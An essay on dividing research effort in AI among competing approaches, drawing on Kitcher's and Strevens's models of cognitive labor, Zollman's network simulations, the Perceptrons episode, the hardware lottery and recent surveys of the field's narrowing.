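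The claim has a fixed definition and date, so the forecaster can also use her credences in the movement test, which she could not do with a log of medians.

A claim about a paradigm, such as "Deep learning suffices for AGI", has no deadline, so nobody will ever be able to mark it false on a particular day. A researcher can still record her credence in it, but others can check only how likely she thinks each test result is if the claim is true and if it is false. She should also include an entry for "something not on my list". When she meets a new theory, she should write down the date and the results she already knew, so that she can later tell which of its successes it predicted and which it only explained.

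## Should a whole field move as far as its members' beliefs do?

Even if every researcher in a field revises their beliefs perfectly, the field can still respond badly to a success, because its members also have to decide what to work on. Kitcher (1990) illustrates this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a story about chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence gives the old phlogiston theory a 51% chance of being true and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry 49%. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If all chemists work on the theory they think more probable, they all switch when they hear the result. Each has behaved reasonably, but nobody is left to develop phlogiston theory, which still has a 49% chance of being true.

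Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, separates believing a theory from pursuing it, but he doesn't think this distinction alone explains why a researcher would pursue a theory she thinks is less probable. If she only wants true beliefs for herself, she has good reason to work on the theory she thinks is true. Working on the less probable one makes sense only if others are working on the more probable one and she cares whether the whole group finds the answer.

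In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift. The philosopher Philip Kitcher allows that du Toit may have chosen irrationally, but still thinks his choice benefited geology.

### How to divide a hundred researchers

Suppose 100 researchers can each choose between two approaches to AGI, exactly one of which can work. They all give the favourite an 80% chance of working and the alternative 20%. If n people pursue the workable approach, they solve the problem with probability n / (n + 20). Twenty people have a 50% chance, 40 have 67% and 100 have 83%, so each additional person adds less than the one before.

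With x people on the favourite, the field's chance of success is:

0.8 × x / (x + 20) + 0.2 × (100 − x) / (120 − x)

The best split is the one where an extra person would add equally to either side. Setting the two gains equal gives:

**(x + 20) / (120 − x) = √(0.8 / 0.2) = 2**

So x is about 73. Splitting the field 73 to 27 gives a 74% chance of success, compared with 67% if everyone works on the favourite.

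Now a surprise raises the favourite to 95%. The same equation puts 94 people on it and leaves six on the alternative.

| Credence in the favourite | Best split | Chance of success with the best split | Chance if all join the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 to 50 | 71% | 42% |
| 80% | 73 to 27 | 74% | 67% |
| 90% | 85 to 15 | 77% | 75% |
| 95% | 94 to 6 | 79.5% | 79.2% |

A field's effort can sometimes move more than its members' beliefs. When belief in the favourite rises 30 points, from 50% to 80%, the favourite gains 23 people. When it rises another 15 points, to 95%, the favourite gains 21 more. At 95%, keeping the last six people on the alternative adds only 0.3 points to the chance of success, and above about 97% everyone should join the favourite. A minority on the alternative is therefore valuable mainly while there is real doubt.

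The example also leaves out the possibility that the right approach is one nobody has thought of. If so, the field needs some people who are working on neither of the example's two approaches.

### Can ambition spread people out?

No one assigns researchers to approaches in this way, but Kitcher suggests that selfishness may help distribute them. Suppose everyone wants a prize for solving the problem, and each person in the successful group is equally likely to win it. A crowded approach then becomes less attractive because each person working on it has a smaller chance of winning if it succeeds.

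In the example, prize-seekers would settle with 92 on the favourite and 8 on the alternative, which gives a 71% chance of success. That is better than the 67% chance if everyone worked on the favourite, but worse than the best split. Once credence in the favourite passes about 85%, though, the prize no longer keeps anyone on the alternative. At 90%, the best split would still put 15 people there. So ambition helps least after a surprise that makes one approach look clearly better.

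Kitcher found a further difficulty with approaches that need many people before they make much progress. One person who leaves the favoured approach can't achieve enough alone to make the move worthwhile. A laboratory head who takes a whole group along can, so Kitcher thought a certain amount of local autocracy might help. Yann LeCun's world-model company could play this role in AI.

Michael Strevens developed Kitcher's idea in a paper on the priority rule, the custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of allocating resources among research programmes. Strevens argues that the priority rule is especially efficient when a second success would add little benefit to society, as with a second proof of a theorem.

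Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this argument assumes the first result is sound. The rule gives little or nothing to those who come second, so it discourages the replications that would test that assumption. Replication is needed for a benchmark score from a private model, though hardly for a theorem with a computer-checked proof. Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* mentions a more general objection from Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg. In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, researchers know how their colleagues are distributed and how likely each approach is to succeed. Researchers who know only what nearby colleagues are doing may divide the work quite differently.

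AI companies are also rewarded for things other than being first. A company that copies the leading method may earn nearly as much as the one that invented it, and investors may consider the copy less risky than an untried alternative. In that case, the reward for being first gives the company little reason to try a different method.

### When good communication does harm

Kitcher's researchers already agree about the evidence, whereas Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated researchers who gather evidence and learn from one another. He concluded that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results.

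In a hypothetical example, doctors are choosing between two drugs. The old one works half the time. The new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and the doctors don't know which. In each round, every doctor gives the drug she thinks is better to 1,000 patients, then applies Bayes' rule to her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. The old drug's success rate is already known, so the doctors learn nothing by using it.

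Suppose the new drug is better but, by chance, gives poor results at first. If all the doctors see all the results, they may all give it up at once, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some will probably keep using the new drug until its results improve. In Kevin Zollman's simulations, groups arranged in a ring took longer to agree but were more often right.

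The effect turned out to be fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 runs of the simulation for each of many settings. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5% or more. Large groups also did well however they communicated. With 100 doctors and a drug that worked 50.1% of the time, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

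So isolation helps only when learning is hard, which happens when the options are nearly equal, there are few researchers, or each round brings little data. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better, such as having some members stubbornly keep exploring or requiring stronger evidence before anyone gives up an approach, which keep researchers testing both options without hiding data from anyone.

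It isn't obvious which settings match AI. The field is large and has a lot of data about language models, but it has made only a few serious attempts at some of the alternatives. Once a field abandons an approach, it stops getting data on it, as happens with the new drug.

People solving puzzles show a similar trade-off. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which someone in the group found the best solution in 44.1% of trials when members couldn't see one another's work, and in 33.3% when they always could. But the isolated groups' average solutions were worse because members couldn't copy good ideas. Groups whose members saw one another's solutions only every third round kept much of the benefit of both arrangements. The simulations in *Group problem solving* also favour semi-isolated groups.

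Secrecy between AI companies is a poor substitute for this kind of isolation, because rivals hear about the successes that draw people towards an approach but miss many of the failures.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Zollman's doctors share data, but researchers often share only their conclusions. This creates a different problem, because one result can reach a person by several routes.

Suppose three researchers each give the scaling hypothesis a 30% chance. Mei and Tomas read about the same success, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, and both correctly move to 63%. Ruth hasn't read about it, but she hears that both have changed their minds. She treats their opinions as two independent pieces of evidence, multiplies 4 by 4 and moves to 87%. Mei then learns that Ruth, whom she respects, is at 87%. She assumes Ruth has seen new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16, and moves from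 63% to 96%.

All of this came from one result, and the evidence supports 63%. Nobody misread the result, but Ruth didn't ask whether Mei and Tomas had the same source, and Mei didn't notice that Ruth's opinion was partly based on Mei's own.

They could avoid the error by exchanging likelihood ratios and the results behind them. Ignoring colleagues altogether would also be a mistake. If Tomas had run an unpublished experiment, his opinion would have contained evidence that the others lacked. A researcher can preserve such evidence by writing down her view before she hears anyone else's.

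What colleagues choose to work on is weaker evidence still, since a student may join a language-model group for its jobs and computers.

Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues believe. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers. They asked whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents had guessed on average that 47% would. Anyone who moved towards scaling because they thought about half their colleagues believed in it was relying on far more agreement than existed. The survey is little evidence of whether the 17% were right, and its results are now dated, but researchers could easily make the same mistake again in a field where enthusiasts publish most.

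### The retreat from neural networks

The standard cautionary tale in AI is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The perceptron was an early neural network, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert proved that simple versions, with one layer of adjustable connections, could not do certain tasks, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece, unless they became impractically large or complex. They had no such proof for networks with several layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons to several layers was sterile, but they called for research to test that judgment.

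Work on neural networks shrank for more than a decade while symbolic AI dominated. In 1986, twenty-six years before AlexNet's victory, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers to form useful internal representations.

This looks like Kitcher's problem. Many people abandoned the whole paradigm because of a result that applied to one variant, while a minority, including Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and Kunihiko Fukushima, kept working on it. The episode fits Zollman's model less well, because the field was reacting to a mathematical argument rather than a run of unlucky data. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran has also argued that the usual story overstates the book's effect, since researchers had begun to abandon the paradigm before it appeared.

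It is hard to say how much the retreat from neural networks slowed progress. With three times as many people, the field might have been using backpropagation widely by 1975, but it would not have had AlexNet, because the computers and labelled photographs didn't exist. If hardware was the main limit, the best number of neural-network researchers in 1975 may have been small.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues more broadly from that history that an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations done in parallel, which ordinary processors do slowly. They became practical when researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker worries that the industry is now tailoring chips more and more to today's networks, which makes other approaches more expensive to try.

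When an alternative approach fails on hardware that doesn't suit it, the failure is only weak evidence against the approach. Suppose a researcher gives an approach a 20% chance of being right, but it runs so badly on existing chips that a test would fail 90% of the time even if the approach were sound, and 95% of the time if it weren't. A failure should lower her estimate only to 19%, and she will learn little more until someone tests the approach on suitable hardware.

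But the hardware available to researchers isn't entirely a matter of luck. Companies now design chips for neural networks because neural networks worked well on earlier chips. We can conclude from the lottery argument that some unsuccessful ideas never had a fair test, but not which of them would have succeeded.

### Is AI research narrowing?

In the newest large measurement, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 2.5 million papers up to 2025 from five disciplines, including 440,000 in computer science. They recorded how often each paper used each term, then measured the distance between randomly chosen pairs of papers on a scale from 0 (identical use of terms) to 1 (no overlap). They call a year's average distance its topic diversity.

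Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell almost linearly from 2015 as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI. The decline began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021, so Bekkerman and colleagues don't attribute it to researchers' use of language models for writing.

This is good evidence that computer science has narrowed, but weaker evidence that AI has. If AI's share of computer science grew from 20% to 50%, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%. The average pair would look more alike even if AI research had stayed just as varied. Papers can also use similar terms but contain different ideas. A paper that uses a language model and a paper that criticizes the whole approach will share much of their vocabulary. Papers may also look more alike because their formats are converging.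 The share of computer science papers that follow a standard seven-section order rose from 1% to 19% over the same period, and format explained most of an apparent narrowing in biology and medicine.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), an older study of AI alone, found that the variety of topics in AI preprints had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and companies specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation. The study predates the boom in language models, so it can't show how the variety of topics has changed since. But it identifies a way for a few companies' choices to spread through the field.

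### What researchers say about scaling

If beliefs alone decided how the field divides its work, most researchers would have to think that scaling is enough. But most respondents to the AAAI survey in early 2025 thought it was not. According to The Decoder, over 60% thought human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods.

The respondents weren't representative of the people who decide where funding goes. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and the AAAI report warns that this group selected itself. Three-quarters of them thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but people who find a topic unimportant are more likely to skip it.

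Even so, the survey suggests that many researchers doubted scaling while their field was converging on deep learning. It can be reasonable, not hypocritical, to build a career on a method one expects to fall short of general intelligence, because language models have many other uses. In the survey, 77% of respondents also put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

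More recently, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI (AI100) found in its November report that scaling was hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. But this was a panel's conclusion, so it doesn't show how opinion in the field is distributed. The panel also reported before OpenAI published its record of falling pretraining loss.

### When everyone should join the favourite

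The case for spreading people out depends on the curve in the example, where each newcomer adds less than the last. Some work is the other way round at first. Kitcher also considers approaches that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people, then improve quickly and finally level off. A simple curve of this kind gives n people on a workable approach the following chance:

3(n/100)² − 2(n/100)³

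Ten people now have a 3% chance of success, 50 have a 50% chance, and 100 are certain to succeed. With credences of 80% and 20%, putting all 100 on the favourite gives an 80% chance of success, while the 73 to 27 split gives only 69%. Everyone should join the favourite even if its credence is 51%, which is the behaviour that looked foolish in the story about the chemists.

If the field had 200 people, it could put 100 on each approach and be certain of success. So the right policy depends not only on how likely each approach is to work, but also on how many people the field has compared with how many one approach needs.

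Modern AI has some returns to scale. A company can't get a frontier model by combining ten models that were each trained with a tenth of the computation. Shared tools, data and chips also make the next project on the same approach cheaper. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that shared tools and benchmarks make the concentration on language models understandable. But it argues that progress is fastest when researchers explore more varied solutions, and that a popular design may be a local optimum, better than similar designs but worse than a very different one.

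One of its arguments is that a model that writes piece by piece accumulates errors as its output gets longer. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 500-step answer would succeed less than 1% of the time. But systems that check their work can correct mistakes, and in 2026 they produced proofs much longer than 500 steps. The argument is therefore stronger for tasks without a good checker. The general claim about diversity holds for the first curve but not the second.

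The best way to divide money among approaches may also differ from the best way to divide researchers. A large training run needs its computation in one place, which favours concentrating money, but the ten-thousandth researcher to work on language models may add very little. A field could then put most of its computation into one approach and still spread its researchers more widely, provided that those working on alternatives get enough computation for a fair test.

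GESDA's *Alternative AI* predicts that alternative approaches will become "intellectual backwaters" if scaling laws hold. That would be no great loss if scaling is enough to reach AGI, but the laws could hold even if scaling isn't enough.

Another argument for concentrating on the favoured method is that AI systems might do the exploring later. If language models fall short of AGI but become good enough researchers to invent their successor, improving them may be the fastest way to get it. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite view, that current architectures may be unable to invent the ones that would reach AGI because they can't reliably make the conceptual leaps required. On that view, people have to keep exploring now, and a field that trains all its students in one method may lose the skills it will need.

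Several kinds of evidence would help decide between concentrating and spreading out:

- **What the last recruits add.** Funders could compare the progress of teams that grew with that of similar teams that didn't. If doubling the people or computation on an approach more than doubles its chance of success, the case for concentration is strong.
- **How alternatives respond to investment.** Researchers could test them at several sizes, with well-tuned software and suitable chips. An alternative that starts behind but improves faster as it grows deserves more people, while one that stays flat after a fair test deserves fewer.
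- **Whether AI can find a new paradigm.** An AI system could try to invent a method that differs from its own in ways that judges have specified beforehand, and that beats it on a task fixed in advance. A success would make it safer to postpone exploration, provided the developers also reported the failed attempts.
- **How quickly a field can restart.** If newcomers can revive a neglected approach within a year or two, a handful of specialists may be enough to keep it alive. If it takes a decade to rebuild the expertise, letting them leave is a much bigger gamble.
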